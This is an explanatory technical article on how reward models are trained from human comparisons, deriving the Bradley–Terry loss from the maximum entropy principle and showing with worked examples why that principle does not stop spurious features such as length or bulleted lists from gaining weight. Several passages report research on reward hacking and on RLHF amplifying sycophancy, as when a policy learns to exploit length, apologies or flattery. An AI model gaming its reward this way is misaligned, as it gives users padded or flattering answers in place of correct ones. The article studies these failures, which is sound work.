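# Maximum entropy classifiers and spurious features in reward models

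## Reward models, human comparisons and spurious features

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements so that the responses people prefer score higher, then use the scores to train the language model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful for training on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear.

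A reward model can match human choices by relying on spurious features. If the better answers in the training data also tend to contain more bullet points, a model that rewards bullet points will match most of the human choices, but it will also reward bullet points in bad answers. The principle of maximum entropy seems to protect against this. It is a rule for choosing probabilities that adds as little as possible to what the data establish, and the standard reward model satisfies it.

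### How choices become data

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a labeller's choice of the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two main sources of comparisons: paid labellers who follow detailed written instructions, and ordinary users, when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side and asks which is better. The interface often collects more than a choice. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. For training, the developers used only which response the labeller preferred, not how strongly.

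The winning response in a human comparison only has to be better than the other one, so a pair is usable even if both responses are wrong. The label also doesn't record why the winner was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this a central criticism, because the model has to infer from patterns across many comparisons which quality decided each one. If most winners are detailed and polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where neither matters.

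### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the reward-model version from this in a few steps. Write each strength as exp(r), where r is a score that can be any number, and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

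P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Probabilities of independent choices multiply, and sums are easier to handle than products, so in practice one takes logarithms and minimises the average over all comparisons of

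−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as a measure of value.

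Each competitor in a sport or on a chatbot leaderboard can have its own score because it plays many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite a leaderboard on which 130 models played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. But a response in reward-model data typically appears in one comparison, and the finished model must score responses that nobody has compared. It can do that only through features that responses share, which allows spurious features to affect its scores.

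The simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to work by Springall in 1973, makes the score a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

where x is the prompt, y the response, each f a feature and each w its weight. Subtract the score of B from the score of A, and the result is

r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, with d₁ = f₁(A) − f₁(B), and so on.

Each d is the difference in features between two responses. The comparisons affect the weights only through these differences, and fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on them. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, has a difference of zero and doesn't affect the fit.

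The prompt can still affect which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A weighted sum of features can express this only if one of the features combines the task with the length.

Suppose a reward model has two features, correctness with weight 2 and a bulleted list with weight 0.5, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Response A is correct and in plain prose, while response B is wrong and has a list. The feature differences, A minus B, are 1 and −1, so the score difference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the model gives A a 0.82 chance of winning. With no weight on lists, the chance would be 0.88. If two correct responses differ only in the list, the one with the list has a 0.62 chance of winning.

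Large reward models have no such list of features. In the most common design, according to Lambert, a single linear layer computes the score from the numbers in a language model's last layer at the end of the response. The score is still a weighted sum, but training adjusts the features as well as the weights.

### Optimising a policy against the score

The language model that writes the responses is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Developers adjust it to earn a high average score without straying too far from where it started. In symbols, they maximise

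E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ the starting policy, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A larger β means harder optimisation. The problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study what optimisation does to unwanted behaviour:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

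Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A cruder method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score.

The exponential makes small weights matter. If half of the starting policy's correct answers use a list and the answers are otherwise equal, then with β = 4 the weight of 0.5 on lists multiplies the odds of a list by e², from 1 to about 7.4. Lists then appear in 88% of the correct answers, although the same weight moves a single comparison only from 50% to 62%.

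By then the responses no longer look like the ones people compared. Developers therefore prefer comparisons between responses from the model in training or a closely related model, and they may collect several rounds. For the same reason, a good result on held-out comparisons is weak reassurance. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used the name reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low test error but produces poor behaviour once a policy optimises it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the learned reward and the true one grew with optimisation strength along a predictable curve.

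### Core features, spurious features and annotator biases

Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the labeller's culture and the interface on the screen. What follows depends on which of these should count and which actually influence the labeller.

A core feature is one the reward is meant to track. Correctness is the plainest example. (Some papers say "causal feature".)

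A spurious feature predicts choices in the data without causing them. Suppose the responses come from several writers, and the better writers happen to use bulleted lists. Labellers choose these writers' answers because they are correct, but the chosen answers also tend to contain lists. In principle, we could test whether the lists matter by removing the list from a response, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether people choose differently. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) formally assumes that changing a spurious feature in this way does not affect people's choices, and builds its theory on that assumption.

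An annotator bias fails that test. It causes people's choices but should not count in the reward. Flattery is the standard example. A mediocre answer wins more votes if it praises the user or agrees with the user's mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may well hold the mistaken belief.

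The remedy depends on whether labellers themselves favour the spurious feature. If two answers differ only in whether they use a list, labellers will split about evenly, so well-chosen comparisons by the same people provide evidence against the feature. But labellers will prefer a flattering answer to one that differs only in lacking the flattery, and more such comparisons will strengthen the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry form, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity gives agreeing answers the higher average score exactly when the labellers, measured in average log-odds, favour agreement. A perfect fit therefore reproduces the labellers' bias, and any correction has to come from something other than their votes.

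The literature does not always distinguish spurious features from annotator biases. Moya and colleagues count a labeller's preference for longer or more formal answers as a source of spurious features, although this is hard to reconcile with their assumption that changing such features leaves preferences unchanged. Some features also belong in both classes. Length is spurious to the extent that longer answers happen to be more complete, and an annotator bias to the extent that people simply like long answers.

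### Chance correlation and stable correlation

A spurious feature can come to predict choices in two ways, and more data cures only one of them.

The first is luck. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with quality, such as whether a response contains a semicolon, and exactly one response in each of 100 comparisons has it. The response with the semicolon wins 50 times on average, but a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, happens about once in eighteen tries. With 200 irrelevant features, about eleven will look that lopsided. If the semicolon were a reward model's only feature, a 60–40 split in its favour would give it a weight of log(60/40), about 0.41. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical deviation shrinks to half a percentage point and the weight to about 0.02.

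The second is a correlation in the source of the data. If the better writers use lists, responses with lists may win 70% of comparisons, whether there are 100 or a million. In both cases, a model with the list as its only feature gives it a weight of log(70/30), about 0.85. That weight may change once the model also includes correctness. The correlation does no harm while it lasts, but it breaks when the writers change or when optimisation trains the policy to format wrong answers as lists.

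Moya and colleagues formalise this by splitting a model's shortfall on new data into an estimation term, which vanishes as comparisons accumulate, and a shift term, which depends on the difference between training and deployment and does not vanish. They tested the idea on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and a few other attributes were only correlated with the right choice. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. Accuracy was 92% on new pairs from the training distribution, 74% when they suppressed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. Testing only on the training distribution would not have revealed these drops. In a companion experiment with a small neural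 network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Selective Tie Learning* that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the reliance on spurious features.

The two kinds can mix. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment in which a known formula set the labels, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and they varied the correlation between the two in training. At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on similar data and 57.8% on data where the correlation was negative. Part of that drop has another cause, because the accuracy of a model trained with no correlation also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the extra loss to a shortage of comparisons that show which feature matters when the two nearly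 always move together, so that telling them apart takes far more data. A stable correlation can therefore also make chance errors larger and slower to shrink as data is added.

### Entropy and log loss

Two quantities remain to define. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a comparison in which A wins with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a binary outcome with probability p is 0.693 at p = 0.5, where the outcome is most uncertain, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

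Log loss is the average negative log of the probability that a model gave to each choice people made. For a reward model, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If people compare two responses ten times and choose A in eight, a model that gives A probability p has a log loss of −(0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)).

| Model's probability for A | Entropy of the model's distribution | Log loss on the ten choices |
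|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.640 |

Entropy depends only on the model and is highest at 0.5. Log loss is lowest at 0.8, the frequency in the data, and is higher for the overconfident model because of the two choices that went the other way. Maximising entropy without constraints would give 0.5 regardless of the data. If the model must give A the same average success as the data, the probability must be 0.8. With many prompts and features, many distributions still meet such constraints, and the maximum entropy principle selects the one with the greatest entropy. When the constraints are on averages of features, that distribution has the Bradley–Terry form.

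A maximum entropy reward model assumes nothing beyond the feature averages it is fitted to match, so a developer might hope that it will give no weight to a feature that merely accompanies good answers. Does maximising entropy keep weight off spurious features? If it does so only for some of them, what must the developer add to deal with the rest?

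## How maximising entropy produces the multinomial logit

The maximum entropy (MaxEnt) principle produces the multinomial logit when each constraint fixes the average of one feature. In this model, an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case. The derivation shows where each feature's weight comes from.

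### From Laplace to language processing

Pierre-Simon Laplace used a simple version of the idea two centuries ago, treating two events as equally likely if nothing distinguishes them. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made it a general principle in 1957, when he showed that the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow from maximising entropy subject to what is known about a physical system. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit Jaynes with building on Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory to argue for using entropy in a much wider range of statistical problems.

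*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) turned the principle into a practical method for classifying text. Its opening example is the translation of the English word "in" by an expert who always picks one of five French phrases: *dans*, *en*, *à*, *au cours de* or *pendant*. Infinitely many models are consistent with this fact, including one that always predicts *dans*. The MaxEnt model gives each phrase a probability of 1/5, because any other distribution would assume something the data don't support. If the expert is also known to choose *dans* or *à* half the time, the MaxEnt model gives those two phrases 1/4 each and the other three 1/6 each, because nothing in the data distinguishes the phrases within either group.

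Berger and colleagues summarise the method as "model all that is known and assume nothing about that which is unknown". "All that is known" means the constraints, which someone has to choose. Berger and colleagues distinguish a feature, a function of the input and the option, from a constraint, an equation requiring the feature's average under the model to equal its average in the data. Adding a feature to a MaxEnt model means adding such an equation.

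We can solve the translation example by inspection because its two facts don't overlap. We can't do this when facts overlap, such as when a response can be both correct and long.

### The problem to solve

Number the comparisons i = 1, …, N and the options within a comparison j = 1, 2, and so on. Let pᵢⱼ be the model's probability that a person chooses option j in comparison i, let fₖ(i, j) be the value of feature k for that option, and let cᵢ be the option the person actually chose. The quantity to maximise is the average entropy over the observed comparisons:

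H = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

This conditional entropy measures uncertainty about the choice given the prompt and the options. The model does not describe which prompts or responses occur.

The probabilities in each comparison must add up to 1:

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = 1 for every i

There is also one feature-expectation constraint for each feature:

Mₖ = Dₖ for every k, with Mₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j) and Dₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ fₖ(i, cᵢ)

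Mₖ is the average value of feature k in chosen options under the model's predicted probabilities, and Dₖ is the average in the options people chose. If people chose the longer of two responses 65% of the time, the model must also give the longer response an average probability of 65%. It need not match finer details of the data, such as how often people chose longer responses on coding prompts.

Berger and colleagues point out that the constraints can't contradict one another, since they all come from the same sample and the observed choices satisfy all of them. Infinitely many models usually meet the constraints, but only one has the maximum entropy. If two different models tied for the maximum, a mixture of them would also meet the constraints and would have more entropy than either, because entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities.

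### Solving for the probabilities

The usual tool for maximising under constraints is the Lagrangian. It adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier, and then treats the probabilities as free. Write wₖ for the multiplier of feature k's constraint and μᵢ for the multiplier that makes the probabilities in comparison i add up to 1:

L = H + Σₖ wₖ (Mₖ − Dₖ) + (1/N) Σᵢ μᵢ (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ − 1)

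At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢⱼ is zero. The derivative of −p log p is −log p − 1, and the other terms are linear in pᵢⱼ, so

(1/N) [−log pᵢⱼ − 1 + Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j) + μᵢ] = 0

Call the weighted sum of features the score, r(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j). Rearranging gives log pᵢⱼ = r(i, j) + μᵢ − 1, and therefore

pᵢⱼ = exp(r(i, j)) · exp(μᵢ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every option in a comparison. Its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1, which fixes it:

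pᵢⱼ = exp(r(i, j)) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ exp(r(i, j))

This is the multinomial logit, derived without assuming an exponential or even a score. The exponential appears because the derivative of entropy contains a logarithm, and the weighted sum appears because each constraint contributes one linear term. The exponential also keeps the probabilities non-negative, as they must be. The University of Rochester's *CSC 446 Notes* give the same algebra line by line for a general set of classes.

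The weight on a feature is therefore the multiplier of its constraint. The greatest attainable entropy changes at the rate −wₖ as the required average Dₖ rises. A large positive weight means that matching the data on that feature greatly reduces the model's uncertainty, while a weight of zero means that the match doesn't reduce it at all.

### Maximum likelihood as the dual problem

The formula still contains unknown weights. To find them, substitute it back into the Lagrangian. Since log pᵢⱼ = r(i, j) − log Zᵢ, the entropy becomes

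H = (1/N) Σᵢ log Zᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ r(i, j)

and the feature terms become

Σₖ wₖ (Mₖ − Dₖ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ r(i, j) − (1/N) Σᵢ r(i, cᵢ)

The double sums cancel, and the normalisation terms are zero. What remains depends only on the weights:

(1/N) Σᵢ [log Zᵢ − r(i, cᵢ)] = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(cᵢ)

where pᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the choice that was made. The right-hand side is the log loss. In optimisation, the function left after this substitution is the dual of the original problem, and the theory of Lagrange multipliers turns the search for the greatest entropy into a search for the weights that minimise it. Minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood. So there are two ways to reach one model: maximise entropy over all distributions that match the feature averages, or assume the multinomial logit from the start and fit it by maximum likelihood.

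The link also shows in the gradient. The derivative of log Zᵢ with respect to wₖ is Σⱼ pᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j), the model's expected value of the feature in comparison i. The derivative of the average log-likelihood is therefore

Dₖ − Mₖ

or the data average minus the model average. If chosen responses contain more of a feature than the model expects, its weight rises. If they contain less, it falls. Training stops when the two averages agree for every feature, which is exactly when the constraints hold. Log loss is a convex function of the weights, so there is no second, worse minimum to get stuck in.

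The greatest entropy and the smallest log loss are also the same number. Take any model that meets the constraints and any set of weights. For that model the constraint terms in L are zero, so L equals its entropy. But the log loss at those weights is the largest value L can take over all models. So the entropy of every model that meets the constraints is at most the log loss of every multinomial logit on the same features. Entropy pushes up from below, log loss comes down from above, and they meet at the MaxEnt model. (If some weights separate the chosen from the rejected options perfectly, the log loss approaches this value only as the weights grow without limit.)

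Economists reached the same result separately. In *A Microeconomic Interpretation of the Maximum Entropy Estimator of Multinomial Logit Models*, Donoso and de Grange (2010) credit Anas with showing in 1983 that maximising entropy and maximising likelihood share their optimality conditions, and so their solution. They explain that this is because one problem is the dual of the other. They were responding to critics of MaxEnt models of urban travel, who objected that the parameters merely adjusted to constraints the modeller had imposed and didn't describe how travellers behave. Because the two methods give identical estimates, the objection applies equally to a model fitted by maximum likelihood.

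In practice the dual is much easier to solve, because it has only one unconstrained weight per feature, while the original problem has a probability for every option in every comparison, all linked by the constraints. Berger and colleagues found the weights with an algorithm designed for the purpose, called improved iterative scaling. Reward-model training uses gradient descent on the same function.

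### Two options and the Bradley–Terry model

With only A and B on offer, the multinomial logit is the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where each d is a feature difference. Mohri, in *Maximum Entropy Models, Logistic Regression*, makes the same reduction and describes logistic regression as the two-class case of conditional MaxEnt. The constraints simplify too. Since one of the two options always wins, subtracting B's features from both sides leaves a condition on differences alone:

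(1/N) Σᵢ P(A wins comparison i) dₖᵢ = (1/N) Σ dₖᵢ over the comparisons A won

The original Bradley–Terry model, with a separate strength for each competitor, is a special case. Each competitor has its own feature, equal to 1 for that competitor and 0 for all others. The constraint for each competitor then requires its expected number of wins to equal its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues trace this derivation to Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988. Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula to rate chess players in 1928. *To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) states the derivation in one sentence.

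The logistic curve depends on the choice of Shannon entropy as well as on matching the averages. If a different concave function replaces entropy, the same argument produces a different curve. One such function gives probabilities that follow the Cauchy distribution instead of the logistic.

### One hundred comparisons by hand

Suppose A is the better response in all of 100 comparisons. It is also the longer one in 80 of them.

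| | Comparisons | A wins | B wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| A is shorter | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

A wins 75% of the time whether it is longer (60 of 80) or shorter (15 of 20), so length makes no difference once quality is fixed. Longer responses still win 65 of the 100 comparisons, because the better response is usually longer. Length is a spurious feature here, and its correlation with winning comes from the source of the responses.

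Start with quality as the only feature, worth 1 for the better response and 0 for the other. The feature difference is 1 in every comparison, so the model gives A the same probability, σ(w), in all of them. The constraint requires that probability to be 0.75, and the weight follows:

w = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Other models also meet this constraint. For example, a model could give A an 80% chance of winning when it is longer and 55% when it is shorter, which also averages 75% over the 100 comparisons. Its entropy is 0.538, against 0.562 for a uniform 75%. The MaxEnt model treats the two groups alike because nothing in the quality constraint distinguishes them. Consistent with the bound from the dual, a logit model's log loss is 0.627 at a quality weight of 2 and reaches its minimum at a weight of ln 3, where it equals the greatest entropy, 0.562. This weight is also the rate at which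 the greatest entropy falls as the required win rate rises. Raising the required rate from 75% to 76% lowers the greatest entropy by about 0.011, or 1.10 times one percentage point.

Now make length the only feature, worth 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter. The difference is 1 in 80 comparisons and −1 in 20. The model gives the longer response the probability σ(w) everywhere, and the constraint sets it to 0.65:

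w = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

Gradient ascent finds the same weight. At a weight of zero, the model's predicted win rate for the longer response is 50%, while the rate in the data is 65%, so the gradient is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. A step of four times the gradient takes the weight to 0.60, where the predicted rate is 64.6%. The next step takes it to 0.617 and the one after that to 0.619, where the predicted and observed averages agree to three decimals.

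| Feature in the model | What the constraint fixes | Weight | Greatest entropy = smallest log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 0.693 |
| Quality | Better response wins 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| Length | Longer response wins 65% | 0.62 | 0.647 |

The length model satisfies its constraint exactly but describes the choices badly. It gives A a 35% chance of winning in the 20 comparisons where A is shorter, although A won 75% of them. It predicts 59 wins for A in total (52 when longer and 7 when shorter) instead of 75. The constraint allows this because it fixes only how often the longer response wins. Maximising entropy also gave length a substantial weight, although length had no effect on anybody's choice. With both features included, the model must match two averages at once, and the length weight need no longer be 0.62.

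### The same formula from assumptions about choosers

MaxEnt derives the multinomial logit from what a modeller should believe given some averages. Psychologists and economists derived the same model from assumptions about the people who choose.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce began with an axiom about how choice probabilities change with the menu. If S is a smaller menu taken from a larger menu T, the probability of choosing i from S is its probability in T, rescaled so that the options in S add up to 1:

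P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σ P(k from T), summed over the options k in S

If we take each option's probability in T as its strength, the strength ratio follows, and the logarithm of a strength is a score. The axiom also means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The economist Daniel McFadden connected the formula to utility in work published in 1974. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility v plus a random term, and the person takes whichever option has the higher total. The random terms stand for moods, misreadings and tastes the researcher can't observe. L. L. Thurstone had proposed such a model in 1927 with normally distributed noise. McFadden used noise for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)), now called the Gumbel distribution. Write a =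 exp(v(A)) and b = exp(v(B)). Multiplying the density of A's total utility at t by the chance that B's total is lower, and adding up over all t, gives

P(A beats B) = ∫ a e^(−t) exp(−(a + b) e^(−t)) dt = a / (a + b)

which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to utilities. As McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports, the result also holds in reverse. If the random terms are independent and identically distributed, Luce's formula holds across choice sets only when the noise has this shape. (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that now belongs to a different one.) Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might look like this. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it is roughly normal, as Thurstone assumed. If it is the largest of them, the limit for many common distributions is the Gumbel. The fitted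 models are usually very similar, so comparison data will rarely show which account is right.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the weak point of the chooser-based derivation. McFadden illustrates Gérard Debreu's 1960 objection with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between them, and then a second bicycle is offered that differs only in colour. Anyone who wanted the pony still wants it, so the pony should keep its 50% and the bicycles should share the rest. The multinomial logit must keep the odds of pony to first bicycle at one to one, so it gives each option a third. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only random utility model with independence of irrelevant alternatives, so avoiding this problem requires a different model.

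The problem matters for language models when people choose among several responses, two of which may be near copies. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies the multinomial logit to choices among several responses. Ordinary pairwise comparisons have no third option, but the model still imposes a related restriction, which is that odds must multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. People who judge A against B on accuracy and A against C on style may not follow this rule.

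*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a hybrid of the two approaches, in which choosers maximise their expected reward plus a perturbation term that may represent a limited capacity to process information. When that term is entropy, the result is again the logit. In this hybrid the reward is known in advance and entropy is part of the chooser's objective, whereas in the MaxEnt derivation the modeller maximises entropy to find the weights.

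Every derivation gives the same formula, but the meaning of a weight depends on the derivation. In McFadden's, a weight of 0.62 on length means that people get utility from length. In the MaxEnt derivation, it means that longer responses won 65% of the comparisons and that the model could match that figure only with this weight. In the worked example, only the second interpretation is true. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted entropy was a suitable basis for a theory of choice, and his doubt is reasonable if the theory is meant as psychology. But a developer who interprets a reward model's weights as human values is relying on the psychological interpretation, which the MaxEnt derivation does not support.

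### Reward models as MaxEnt classifiers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the score of the usual reward model as W·h + b, where h is the language model's final hidden state at the last token, which typically has thousands of entries. The constant b cancels in every comparison, so the entries of h are the features and the entries of W are their weights. Developers fit the model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the dual of the entropy problem, so a standard reward model with a linear output layer is a MaxEnt classifier on its last-layer features. If training reaches the minimum, the average of each entry of h over the responses people chose equals the average that the model's choice probabilities predict. Early stopping and penalties on large weights make this match approximate.

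The gradient for a single comparison is the difference in h between the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected response much higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest when the scores are close, which isn't quite right. Choices that were unlikely under the model therefore change the weights most, whatever made them unlikely.

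The equivalence covers only the last layer. MaxEnt determines the weights once the features are fixed, and Berger and colleagues state that the principle does not cover feature selection. In a reward model, training selects the features by adjusting the earlier layers to lower the same log loss. The smallest log loss for a given set of features equals the greatest entropy those features allow, so training favours features whose constraints leave as little entropy as possible. It therefore favours a feature that tracks length whenever that feature helps to predict choices, whether or not it influenced them.

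Another gap is that the conditional derivation strictly gives probabilities only for the inputs in the sample, as Santhanam and Zhang point out in *On logistic regression and maximum entropy approaches*. Applying the same weights to other inputs is natural but requires an extra assumption, and a nearest-neighbour rule could extend the same fitted probabilities differently. Santhanam and Zhang also ask why the constraints should be taken as given, since they are equivalent to the conditions for maximum likelihood. Their alternative derivation models the inputs within each class and reaches the same formula. The first point matters a great deal for reward models, which are used to score new responses. If length predicts choices in the training data, applying the learned weight on length to new responses will reward padding.

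Adopting the maximum entropy principle for an ordinary reward model does not change the loss, so the fitted weights, the scores and the ranking of responses stay the same. The reward models that learned to reward length and apologies therefore already had whatever protection the principle gives against spurious features.

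## What "unbiased" means here, and what the principle guarantees

Jaynes recommended the MaxEnt distribution as the "least biased" guess that agrees with the data. "Unbiased" has at least four meanings here, and a reward model can be unbiased in three of these senses and still reward padding.

### Four meanings of "unbiased"

A distribution is unbiased in Jaynes's sense, or noncommittal, if it encodes no assumptions beyond the stated constraints, as in the translation example. The MaxEnt distribution has this property by construction, provided that entropy is the right measure of how noncommittal a distribution is.

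In statistics, "unbiased" usually describes an estimator whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. The estimated weights of a logistic regression are biased in small samples. *A comprehensive review of bias reduction methods for logistic regression* (Stolte, Herbrandt and Ligges, 2024) gives David Firth's 1993 explanation. At the true weight, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages zero over samples. The estimate is the weight at which the gradient is zero for a given sample. Because the gradient is a curved function of the weight, these estimates don't average to the true weight. On average, they are too far from zero, by a proportion of roughly the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons.

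Suppose the better response wins 75% of the time and a developer fits a quality weight to 20 comparisons. The true weight is ln 3, or 1.10. The fitted weight averages 1.17 over repeated samples, excluding the roughly one in 300 where the better response wins all 20 comparisons and the weight is infinite. This upward bias has little to do with spurious features, because it stretches all the weights by about the same factor, which makes the model overconfident but hardly changes its rankings. If semicolons affect nothing, the harm comes from sampling variation, which puts their fitted weight above zero in some samples and below zero in others.

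Predictions are unbiased in another sense if they have *matched averages*, meaning that the model's average for every feature equals the average in the data. The feature-expectation constraints require this, so MaxEnt predictions have matched averages on the training comparisons. Matching averages can conflict with unbiased estimation. In the simplest case, Firth's correction to the weights is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the data. If the better response wins 15 of 20 comparisons, the corrected probability is 15.5/21, or 0.738, which no longer matches the observed 0.75. According to *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021), this pull towards 1/2 grows as the outcomes become more lopsided.

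A developer worried about length wants *freedom from spurious features*, meaning that the model rewards only features that influenced people's choices. The length-only model fitted earlier to 100 comparisons is noncommittal and exactly matches the average for length in its data. With more comparisons from the same source, its weight would converge to the true log-odds that the longer response wins. Yet it gives length a weight of 0.62, even though length affected nobody's choice.

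### The hopeful argument

The idea that MaxEnt should prevent this can be set out in four steps:

1. The feature averages in the comparisons are what we know about people's preferences.
2. MaxEnt adds nothing to those averages.
3. Relying on a spurious feature would be an addition that the data don't support.
4. Therefore a MaxEnt reward model doesn't rely on spurious features.

The argument rules out any dependence on length that the constraints don't support. When quality was the only constraint, MaxEnt therefore gave A the same chance whether it was longer or shorter.

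But a spurious correlation can enter through premise 1, because a feature average reflects any correlation between the feature and people's choices. Longer responses won 65 of the 100 comparisons and better responses won 75, and both counts are facts about the data. Once a developer makes the average for length a constraint, the model has to match it. Premise 3 then fails, because the data do support the weight on length as a summary of which responses won. The constraints contain no information about causes, so MaxEnt cannot distinguish a spurious correlation from a causal one.

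In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) defends the principle but distinguishes knowing a feature's expected value from knowing that the feature is relevant to the question, whereas premise 1 conflates the two.

| | Expected value known | Expected value unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feature known to be relevant | Reliable answers, if no relevant feature is missing | Right family of distributions, with the weight left to estimate |
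| Relevance unknown | Best available answers, with no guarantee that they are good | No information, so no constraint |

A developer with a very large dataset knows almost exactly how often longer responses win, which puts length in the lower-left cell at best. Caticha adds that the same average can be relevant to one question and not to another. The expected energy of a gas determines its temperature but not the position of a particular molecule. Similarly, the win rate of longer responses helps to predict which of these writers' answers people will choose, but gives little information about which answers are good.

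Caticha uses the distinction to resolve a paradox that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised in 1971. Someone who knows nothing about a three-sided die should give each face probability 1/3, as MaxEnt does without constraints. But the average number of spots must have some value, and for every value except 2, MaxEnt gives the middle face less than 1/3. (If the average is 1.5, it gives 0.27.) Averaging over the possible values therefore gives the middle face less than 1/3, even though we seem to know nothing about the die. Caticha replies that constraining the average, even to an unknown value, already assumes that it is the relevant quantity, so we aren't completely ignorant. A developer who includes a length feature and fits its weight to the data makes the same kind of assumption.

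### The worst-case guarantee

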